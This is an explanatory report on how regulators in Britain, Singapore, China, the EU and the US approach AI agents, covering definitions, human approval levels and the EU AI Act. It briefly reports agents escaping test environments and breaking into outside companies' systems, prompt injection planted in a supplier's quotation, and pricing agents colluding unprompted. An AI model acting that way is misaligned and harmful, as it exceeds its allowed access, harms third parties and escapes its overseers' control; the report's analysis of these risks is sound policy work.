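# Rules for AI agents that act without human approval and deal with other agents: what regulators have proposed and why the rules are hard to specify

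## AI agents, human oversight and the proposals so far

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools such as payment systems or databases. A chatbot asked about hotels only lists them, while an agent can also compare prices, accept one hotel's terms and pay, perhaps within seconds and with nobody approving the steps in between. Companies already use agents for software development, insurance claims and customer service, and consumers are starting to get them. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. The same day, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, stated that the same consumer protection rules apply to these products as to any other, and that similar agents were likely to reach Britain in the coming months (CMA, 2026).

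AI agents sometimes deal with other agents. A company's purchasing agent may bargain with a supplier's sales agent, so that two organisations end up with a deal that no person on either side has read. The laws on contracts, payments and liability mostly developed around decisions made by people, and regulators have spent much of 2026 working out how far those laws apply to agents. Britain, Singapore, China, the European Union and the United States have all produced work on this, but very little of it is new binding law.

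### How an agent works

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body that promotes and regulates the digital sector, describes the usual parts of an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The central part is a model, usually a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text to interpret requests and produce replies. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier steps or dealings. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that it can search the web, write to a database or pay an invoice. IMDA also includes two safety components, controls that restrict what the agent can reach or do and logs that record what it did.

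These parts work in a cycle. The model receives a goal and writes a plan. For each step that needs a tool, it writes a request, such as a call to the payment system with an amount and a payee. The model cannot move money itself, so the software around it, called scaffolding, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next request, or changes the plan if the last request failed, and the cycle runs until the task is complete or something interrupts it. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four regulators coordinate their work, treats this cycle as what makes a system an agent. It does not count an assistant that only looks things up, but other official definitions differ on where an agent begins.

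Much of the regulation of agents concerns what happens after a model requests an action and before the software carries it out. In that interval, a program can compare the request with a spending limit, or a person can read it and refuse. Neither check requires knowing why the model produced the request, which nobody can yet reliably determine from the model's workings.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people tend to conflate when they call an agent powerful. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent with read-only access to a stock database can plan freely but can't spend money, while an agent that follows a rigid procedure can do a lot of damage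 if it holds the company's bank credentials. The distinction is less useful for what IMDA calls computer use agents, which operate a computer and browser as a person would, because that one tool lets them do nearly everything a person can do at a screen.

Plans can go wrong because the model invents facts (known as hallucination) or misreads what the user wanted. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. All the software involved may have worked as its makers intended.

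### Human in, on and out of the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person watches and can intervene, but the action does not wait for approval. "Human out of the loop" means that no person approves or watches the action as it happens, and any review comes afterwards.

Phrases such as "human in the loop" fit single actions better than the whole systems people often use them to describe. IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement. At the strictest, a person reviews and approves everything the agent does. At the second, the agent pauses at significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent pauses only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the loosest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions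 later. IMDA labels this last arrangement "human observes", which could mean the human is on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anyone is watching at the time. An agent that pauses only for large payments has a human in the loop for a £50,000 invoice and possibly nobody for a £50 one. A law that required "a human in the loop" would therefore settle little unless it also specified which actions need one.

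Requiring human approval for every action does little to solve the problem. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to approve whatever a machine proposes. Someone therefore has to decide when the agent must stop and ask. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out in a brief on agents' conflicts of interest that the agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it or the end user might make that choice, with different consequences for the people affected. The CMA, in advice written with the data protection regulator, tells consumers to look for the setting that controls this and reminds them that they can start with the most limited mode.

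In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments of AI agents on the lower and middle levels of a five-level scale. These were "assistants", which propose a step and leave the user to carry it out, or "operators", which finish a bounded job, such as an expense claim, once somebody authorises it. The DRCF described the top two levels, where systems start and coordinate work without constant prompting, as still largely theoretical. That judgement quickly became dated. In July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, some 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

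### A purchasing agent and the parties around it

For example, a company that needs batteries might give a purchasing agent a mandate, meaning the stated limits of what the agent may do on the company's behalf. The agent may buy up to 500 batteries from approved suppliers, at no more than £40 each and £20,000 in total. One approved supplier uses a sales agent to handle its orders, and the two agents negotiate.

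The sales agent opens at £42. The purchasing agent cannot accept that and asks for a lower price. The sales agent offers £39 if the buyer takes 600. The unit price is now within the purchasing agent's mandate, but the quantity and the new total of £23,400 are not. The purchasing agent declines, and they settle on 500 batteries at £39.50, or £19,750. If the company keeps a human in the loop for orders, a manager reads and approves this one before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the manager sees the order appear on a dashboard and may have time to cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the manager first sees the order in the monthly accounts.

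The company is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The supplier is the counterparty, the party on the other side of the dealing. For the supplier's sales agent, the supplier is the principal and the company is the counterparty. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its business or offers it to customers. The battery buyer is both deployer and principal. With Muse, Meta is the deployer and a consumer is the principal.

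That leaves the developer, the company that builds the underlying model or the agent product. There may be more than one, because one firm can train a model and another can turn it into purchasing software. The DRCF describes a "many hands problem", in which accountability fragments across model providers, system providers and the businesses that deploy the result. In its May revision, IMDA changed its description of this supply chain to separate platform providers from companies that build systems and applications.

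### One agent, one firm's agents, and agents of different firms

If the supplier had offered only a price list and an order form, the purchasing agent would have been acting alone. Its deployer would choose its tools, hold its records and be able to switch it off. The remaining risks would depend mostly on whether the deployer had set sensible limits and whether anything enforced them.

Many companies split a job among several agents instead. The DRCF describes how the insurer Allianz has seven specialised agents working together on a single claim for spoiled food. IMDA describes some common arrangements: agents in sequence, each passing its output to the next; a supervisor agent that calls on specialists; and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. The battery buyer could have one agent forecast demand, another collect quotes and another pay, and give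 the bank credentials only to the paying agent. IMDA sees an advantage in giving each agent narrower permissions than a single agent would need to do the whole job. But if the forecasting agent calls for 500 batteries when the factory needs 50, the order that reaches the paying agent looks like any other and is within the mandate. The company can at least trace the mistake, because it owns every agent in the chain and can keep all their logs.

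In agent-to-agent interaction, agents negotiate, transact or pass instructions directly to each other. When the agents belong to different firms, nobody sees both sides of the exchange. A buyer knows what it told its purchasing agent but not what the supplier told its sales agent, and the buyer wants a lower price while the supplier wants a higher one. Each agent also receives the other's messages as text, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from outside content. Security specialists call the exploitation of this weakness prompt injection. A hostile supplier could plant a sentence in a quotation that the purchasing agent treats as an order from the buyer.

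AI agents can cause harm even when no hostile party is involved. The DRCF warns that pricing agents may collude without being instructed to, and that harmful behaviour can arise across a network of agents even when each one appears benign. An inspector who tested the purchasing agent and the sales agent separately could pass both and miss the problem.

### Fixed rules, open-ended duties and technical standards

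A computer can check every limit in the battery mandate. Some legal requirements, such as spending limits, take the same form. They are fixed rules, meaning that anyone can tell from stated facts whether they have been broken. Even then, somebody has to state the facts carefully. If the £40 unit price and the £20,000 total treat value added tax the same way, the limit on the total is redundant, because 500 batteries at £40 come to exactly £20,000. If the total includes the tax at 20 per cent and the unit price excludes it, each £40 battery costs £48 and the total covers only 416 of them. The mandate does not settle which reading is right, so whoever writes the software will have to pick one.

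An open-ended duty is a legal requirement that needs judgement to apply. British consumer law, in the CMA's summary, requires businesses to treat people fairly and operate in good faith. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill on agents that act for consumers, would require the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. Suppose the sales agent sends a message falsely claiming that another buyer is about to take the last 500 batteries. The order's price, quantity, total and supplier all comply with the mandate, but no one can tell from the order whether the supplier dealt fairly.

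A technical standard is a published specification, usually voluntary, for how to build or test a system. The specifications that IMDA lists include the Model Context Protocol, which standardizes how agents communicate with tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which standardizes how agents communicate with each other. A sales agent can comply fully with the Agent2Agent Protocol and still send its false message about the other buyer.

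Legislators can still give private testing legal weight. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, certification by a recognised body under the AI AGENT Act would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that the authorities would assume a certified provider had met its duties until someone showed otherwise. If the certifier's tests were shallow, a broad duty of loyalty or prudence could in practice cover only what those tests checked. The term "guardrail" is also ambiguous. It may mean a legal limit or a piece of software, and IMDA uses it for software that monitors and constrains an agent's behaviour.

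### The main proposals and their legal force

British regulators have published the most. The DRCF's members are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. They warn readers not to take their March paper as current or future policy. On 30 October the four issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to ministers setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

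None of these documents creates a legal duty, but the laws behind them are binding, and regulators have used them. After the CMA raised consumers' statutory rights with Meta, Meta changed Muse's terms and conditions to make them fairer. In finance, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as the firms the FCA already regulates. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) identifies the regulator's main worry as agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms must work out which of those activities need FCA authorisation.

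IMDA's framework is a voluntary collection of best practices for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies and calls it a living document. A Singapore white paper on agents in finance, published in July 2026, is also non-binding.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued guidelines on 8 May, as Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, translates the document's name for itself as "implementation opinions". Such opinions guide officials and industry but are not statutes, though a Chinese company would be unwise to ignore them, given who issued them. China also has a national standard on agents. Under Chinese law, some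 national standards are mandatory and the rest are only recommended.

The American government has so far preferred standards to rules. In February, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) to produce voluntary guidelines, encourage open protocols and fund research into agents' security and identity. NIST first asked the public for comments on agent security and on how agents should prove their identity and authority.

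Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a one-page summary of the June draft, says agents would get secure access to certain large online platforms. In return, they would owe their users a duty of loyalty, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, would keep a register of them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees the bill's appeal as a check on platform power, since a truly independent agent could help people get past the manipulative designs known as dark patterns. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a large omission is that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user.

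Warner's package also contains a Secure AI Development Act, which would set up mandatory secure testing for the most advanced models, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce them.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, differs in being binding legislation specifically on AI. It covers agents through general categories, chiefly "high-risk" systems, rather than being built around them. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's duties take effect in stages.

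Of the entries below, only the AI Act is itself binding law.

| Proposal | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | 2024, amended 2026 | Binding, with duties taking effect in stages | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | 17 February 2026 | Voluntary | Develop shared standards and open protocols for agents |
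| The Future of Agentic AI | DRCF | 31 March 2026 | None; a discussion paper | Define clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval |
| Implementation opinions on agents | Three Chinese government bodies | 8 May 2026 | Policy document, not a statute | Standardise the use of agents while promoting their growth |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | IMDA | 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Voluntary best practice | Limit an agent's reach in advance and keep people accountable |
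| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Senator Warner | 21 July 2026 | Bill; no force unless enacted | Open large platforms to registered agents that are loyal to users |
| Secure AI Development Act | Senator Warner | July 2026 | Bill; no force unless enacted | Test the most advanced models securely before deployment |
| Joint statement on an agentic economy | DRCF | 30 October 2026 | Not binding; explains laws that are | Apply existing law to personal agents |
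| Joint letter on personal AI agents | DRCF | 16 November 2026 | Not binding | Deploy personal agents responsibly |
| Our approach to Agentic AI | FCA | 24 November 2026 | Expectations under existing financial law | Identify which of an agent's activities need authorisation |
| Statement on Muse | CMA | 24 November 2026 | Not binding; explains consumer law, which is | Tell consumers the risks and give them easy control |

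Most of these proposals do not fully cover the battery purchase. Britain's autumn statements are chiefly about personal agents, and consumer law does not protect a company buying 500 batteries. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act provided for individuals to appoint agents, according to a section-by-section guide from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). IMDA does address companies, but one deployer at a time, although its May revision added material on systemic and multi-agent risks. NIST's work on identity for interactions among agents comes closest to addressing the link between the two firms, but it is still research. If the batteries never arrive, or the sales agent's claim about another buyer turns out to be false, the two companies will be arguing under ordinary contract law and whatever terms they agreed before they switched the agents on.

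## Which systems the rules cover

A rule on AI agents has to define which software counts as an agent. British and Singaporean regulators consider what the software can do and how freely it decides. The EU's AI Act classifies software mainly by its purpose. US bank regulators considered the type of technology and excluded agents. Some of these approaches can therefore cover a product that others leave out.

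### Definitions by capability and autonomy

The DRCF defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which agents interact. It mainly considers whether the technology enables a service to take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. The service does not have to use a language model. The DRCF expressly includes recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show somebody, and cites a rule-based model of people's activity patterns from 2000 as an example without a language model.

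Read literally, this definition covers a lot of software that few people would call an agent. A video site's recommender takes in a viewing history, decides what to show and puts a video on the screen, although nobody has delegated a task to it. But the same paper also treats a cycle of planning and acting as the mark of an agent, which would exclude most recommenders. The DRCF can leave this ambiguity unresolved because its paper imposes no duties, and it says it is not trying to agree a common definition for its four members. Legislators writing a statute backed by fines would have to choose between the two tests.

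The DRCF also describes five levels of autonomy. The lowest is the "tool", which does only what the user asks in the moment and takes no action outside the conversation. The next two levels, assistants and operators, made up most deployments in March. A "collaborator" would start and coordinate work without constant prompting but would still need approval for high-impact decisions. An "autonomous actor" would manage resources and improve itself with little human help, perhaps subject to a kill switch or a budget limit. Each level combines a certain degree of initiative, memory, access to tools and human approval, but real products don't always fit these combinations. For example, an agent might remember a year of dealings with a supplier but never start anything unprompted.

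IMDA accepts that there is no agreed definition of an agent. It says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. IMDA acknowledges that older software agents follow deterministic rules, but its framework concentrates on agents that use generative AI. It distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space depends on whether the agent can change data or only read it, and on whether its tools reach only a sandbox (an isolated area where nothing it does affects other systems), the organisation's own systems or outside services. Autonomy depends partly on whether the instructions prescribe a procedure or let the agent use its own judgement. IMDA says most agents in businesses combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

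Two dimensions describe some products better than a single scale does. The rigid agent with bank credentials would rank low on autonomy, but its action-space would still show the danger. But IMDA's approach produces a profile with no cut-off. This suits voluntary guidance, because a company can use the profile to decide how careful to be, but a court couldn't use it to determine whether a duty applied.

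The June draft of the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate started instead from the person the agent serves. It provided for individuals to appoint agents, so the bill could cover purchasing software when a consumer used it but not when a company used the same software to buy batteries.

### How the AI Act classifies a general-purpose agent

The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this deliberate, because lawmakers wanted to regulate AI systems without updating the definitions each time the architecture changed. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions cover agents, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

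Suppose a company sells an office agent that can read email, browse the web, edit documents and fill in forms. The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system its "provider". To classify the agent, the provider would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Check that the product is an AI system.** The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The office agent qualifies. Its degree of autonomy makes no difference at this step, because the phrase takes in nearly the whole range.
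2. **Look at the underlying model.** General-purpose models have their own rules, which bind whoever provides the model. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates the model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Autonomy can therefore matter more for the model than for the agent.
3. **Check the product-safety route.** A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo an outside assessment. An office agent normally isn't either.
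4. **Check the list of sensitive uses.** Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Selecting job applicants is on the list, and so is assessing an individual's creditworthiness. The agent is high-risk if its intended purpose includes any listed use.
5. **Consider the exemption.** A provider can exempt a system by showing, for example, that it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for somebody else's assessment. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.
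6. **Apply what remains.** If the agent is not high-risk, the Act still prohibits harmful manipulation. Transparency rules have also applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content.

Few duties would apply to the battery buyer's purchasing agent, because buying components is not a listed use. Adding a check on the supplier's credit would probably not change that. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, places systems that assess only companies' creditworthiness outside the entry on credit, which protects natural persons.

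The fourth step depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider must determine this purpose before selling the product. That is reasonable for software that sorts X-rays or scores loan applications, but a general-purpose agent's purpose depends on the instructions each user gives it. The same office agent may book a train and later rank job applicants.

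Under its draft, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider's materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding CV screening in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising showed the agent screening CVs. Sellers of general-purpose agents would therefore have to either comply with the high-risk rules or tell customers, in every document, about the many things the agent could do but must not be used for.

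The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. This makes practical sense, since often only the user knows what that will be. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, which refers to the use intended "by the provider", and it would free the makers of the most adaptable products from most of the classification problem. The Commission's guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even when final. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

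If the provider consistently excludes recruitment and a manager uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, responsibility may move to the employer. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For the employer, these would include duties about the design of software that it did not design. A one-sentence instruction from a manager might be enough to change the intended purpose, or it might only count as misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

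The 2026 amendments try to help such a business by requiring the original provider to cooperate with it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A carefully drafted exclusion can therefore keep the provider's product out of the high-risk category and also relieve the provider of the duty to help a customer who adapts it for high-risk use.

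### What two studies of the Act conclude

Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft guidelines' clarity on intended purpose but see a more basic problem in the Act itself. They argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable and that identifiable companies have distinct roles. These assumptions all hold less well for agents. A model's provider cannot foresee every risk that appears once another firm connects the model to tools and customers, and that firm depends on the provider for information about the model. They conclude that policymakers in the EU and elsewhere need to change their approach soon.

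Gardhouse and colleagues open with an example of unreliable performance, a small shop that Anthropic had its Claude model run in its office. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version did better there, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The example also illustrates the problem with classifying systems by purpose, because running a shop is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The Act's high-risk requirements on accuracy and robustness would not apply to an agent designed only for that job, even though it could spend its owner's money badly.

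Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about applying the existing law. They sort agents into nine practical categories and find that the rules depend on the field an agent works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk. A customer service agent that issues refunds usually faces only transparency duties under the AI Act, but data protection law also applies to the order histories it reads. An accounting agent becomes high-risk if it starts to assess individuals' creditworthiness. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, because its architecture is a poor guide to which laws apply.

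Nannini and colleagues' firmest conclusion is that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent's behaviour can change after release, for example because it accumulates memory. The Act permits adaptation that the provider anticipated but treats a "substantial modification" differently, and the boundary between the two can be hard to find for an agent. The conclusion rests on a legal reading of the Act and draft standards, not on tests of agents. They reached it in April, before the Commission's draft guidelines and the final amendments, but neither document makes such drift easier to trace.

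### The amended dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties as follows:

| Route into the high-risk category | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and consumer credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

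Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment moved this cut-off too, so a company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as it avoided a significant redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Agent developers often change models, prompts and tools, so disputes over which changes are "significant" seem likely.

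The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise a system when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with some exceptions. A national authority would normally supervise an agent that an unrelated firm built on the same model, so two agents with identical abilities could have different regulators.

The amended Act now contains the words "Agentic AI", in a list of codes that show which kinds of system a testing body is competent to assess. The code covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most current agents, so it may be unclear which code a testing body needs. Neither code affects whether an agent is high-risk.

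### Agents that reach outside systems during internal tests

EU product law generally imposes duties when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A company may have done neither with an agent it is still testing in a laboratory, yet the agent may reach other people's computers. On 18 September 2026, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into three outside companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using guessed credentials and details it found on the web. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents.

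Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found lawyers and politicians divided on whether the AI Act covers cases involving unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as product legislation and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to these models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the legal powers exist and that the Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. However, Benifei described a power to restrict or recall models "placed on the EU market", and an unreleased model may not meet that condition.

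The Commission replied that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". It counts that lifecycle from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. A spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report required by the Act on a May incident, in which models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission evidently considers at least some internal tests to be covered by the Act.

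Its reply is strongest for a model that the developer already sells or later releases, because the duties then apply to a product on the European market. The reply is weaker for a model that a company keeps permanently for its own use. It also relies on the rules for models, so it leaves open whether an agent built for a test is a regulated system. Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but withdrawing a model that was never on sale would achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators clarify which preventive measures they can demand, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

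### Why US bank regulators left agents out

American banks have long had to manage "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused calculation. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on the subject, issued in 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The guidance also leaves generative and agentic AI models out of its scope because they "are novel and rapidly evolving".

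The agencies gave no other reason, but the definition suggests another difficulty. A credit model produces an estimate, such as a 3 per cent chance of default, which a bank can later compare with actual defaults. An agent that writes to a borrower and rearranges a repayment produces a series of actions, and there may be no single number to check. Instead of trying to adapt the guidance, the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

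Banks are still expected to have controls for the agents that the guidance excludes. The agencies state in a footnote, quoted in the vendor Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise reads the exclusion as leaving these tools subject to the general expectations for banks. But American Banker observed that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

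The exclusion matters less in practice than it seems to, because the guidance was not enforceable for ordinary models either. The agencies told banks that failure to follow it would not lead to supervisory criticism, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks do lack a shared account of what good control of an agent looks like. The exclusion also means that the guidance can cover only part of a single process. If an agent gets a score from a conventional credit model and then acts on it, the guidance covers the model but not the agent.

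### Four borderline cases

Four examples make the differences easier to see. The first is a script that opens each invoice, uses a language model to find the amount and account number, and then pays, always in the same order. The second is a retailer's algorithm that resets its prices every hour after checking its rivals' prices. The third is a recruitment agent that waits for a manager to click "approve" before every step, and the fourth is a document-reading agent that the recruitment agent calls to summarise CVs. The last column covers the case where a bank uses each of these systems.

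| System | DRCF | IMDA | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script with one model call | Unclear; it acts but does not plan | Probably outside; no independent planning | An AI system, but paying invoices is not a high-risk use | Outside, as generative AI |
| Pricing algorithm | Inside | Outside the main focus unless it uses generative AI | An AI system if it infers prices; high-risk only for a few uses | Inside if it rests on statistical or economic theory |
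| Agent with a click at every step | An "assistant", and perhaps not an agent | Inside, with low autonomy | Recruitment is high-risk with or without the clicks | Outside, as agentic AI |
| Sub-agent | Inside | Inside, and also a tool of the agent that calls it | Classified together with the recruitment agent if both serve the high-risk purpose | Outside, as agentic AI |

A test based on planning leaves out the invoice script, although the script has direct access to money. A fraudster could get paid by putting a false account number in an invoice, without the script ever making a plan. The AI Act, by contrast, would count the script as an AI system even if it only copied amounts into a spreadsheet. This broad definition does little harm, because the Act would impose hardly any duties on such a script.

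The pricing algorithm shows the value of the DRCF's broad definition. The DRCF worries about algorithms that learn to coordinate prices, which they can do without a language model, so IMDA's focus on generative AI would leave many of them out. Under the AI Act, an algorithm that always charged 1 per cent less than the cheapest rival might not count as an AI system, since the European Commission stresses that not all automated decision-making software does. A more sophisticated algorithm would count, but Annex III, which covers pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, has no entry for ordinary retail prices. The US bank guidance covers the statistical pricing model but leaves out an agent with the power to change the prices.

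The sub-agent makes it hard to count systems. IMDA notes that a supervising agent can call another agent as a tool, so a company listing its agents' tools might record the document reader as an ordinary program and overlook its ability to make decisions. To keep providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system where they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, even if some parts could claim an exemption alone. A component can be left out of that assessment if it is genuinely separable and does not materially influence the individual decision. The document reader is hard to exclude on that basis, because a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could easily influence the decision. If an outside firm runs the document reader, the two firms also have to work out who is the provider of the combined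 system.

The easiest way to escape a badly drawn rule is to have the agent ask for a click at every step. The DRCF says that agents "do not merely assist", and its scale places a product that leaves execution to the user at the assistant level. If a law attached duties only from the operator level upwards, a developer could avoid them by adding a confirmation button. The manager might press it 200 times in an afternoon without reading anything, and the software would send the same decisions to the same applicants as before. A scope rule that counted those clicks would exempt the software before anyone could consider whether they amounted to real approval.

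Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring a person to take part, and human involvement does not affect whether the system's purpose is on the Annex III list. But the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is merely preparatory, which is one ground for the exemption. A provider of recruitment software therefore has a reason to describe its agent as preparing a shortlist for a manager who makes the decision. Many of these claims should fail, because systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and it is hard to rank applicants by their likely performance without profiling them.

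### The case for a sliding scale

In a call for input, policy sessions and roundtables held by the DRCF (2026), many firms argued against a "blunt, binary label" of agentic or not agentic. They preferred duties that grow heavier with a system's independence and with the harm it could do in its particular job. Under this approach, an agent that arranges a consumer's mortgage would face heavier duties than one that sorts a company's internal calendar, even if both used the same model.

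This would handle several of the borderline cases sensibly. The invoice script could face controls on payments without anyone having to decide whether it was an agent, and a recommender could face few duties or none. It would also spare small firms the cost of rules written for more powerful products. Firms would also benefit from a flexible standard because it gives them more room to argue that their own products belong near the bottom of the scale.

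Autonomy alone is also a poor measure of harm, since the invoice script has almost none and can still pay a fraudster. IMDA's assessment also considers the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions. This brings it closer to the risk the firms have in mind, although each company applies the assessment to itself. Outcomes are even harder to use as a boundary, because many become visible only after the agent has acted, and a developer needs to know during design whether it must build in an approval step or a spending limit.

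A scale would not remove the need for cut-offs either. The battery buyer could make its agent seek approval for orders above £20,000 one day and only for those above £50,000 the next, changing the agent's autonomy without changing the product. A regulator would have to decide whether to base the duties on the setting in use, the loosest setting available or the one the developer shipped. Using the loosest setting would make it harder to avoid the duties by adding a token approval click, but it would burden companies that never turn approval off.

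## When a human must approve an action

The main EU and British rules on human oversight don't require a person to approve everything an AI agent does. Data protection law comes closest, because it treats important decisions about individuals differently when no person is meaningfully involved. IMDA and several technology companies favour requiring approval only for certain actions. This takes far less effort than reviewing everything, but it only works if the deployer picks the right actions and the reviewers notice errors.

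### Data protection law and "meaningful" involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions. An organisation can automate such a decision if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary or if the law authorises it. The organisation must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

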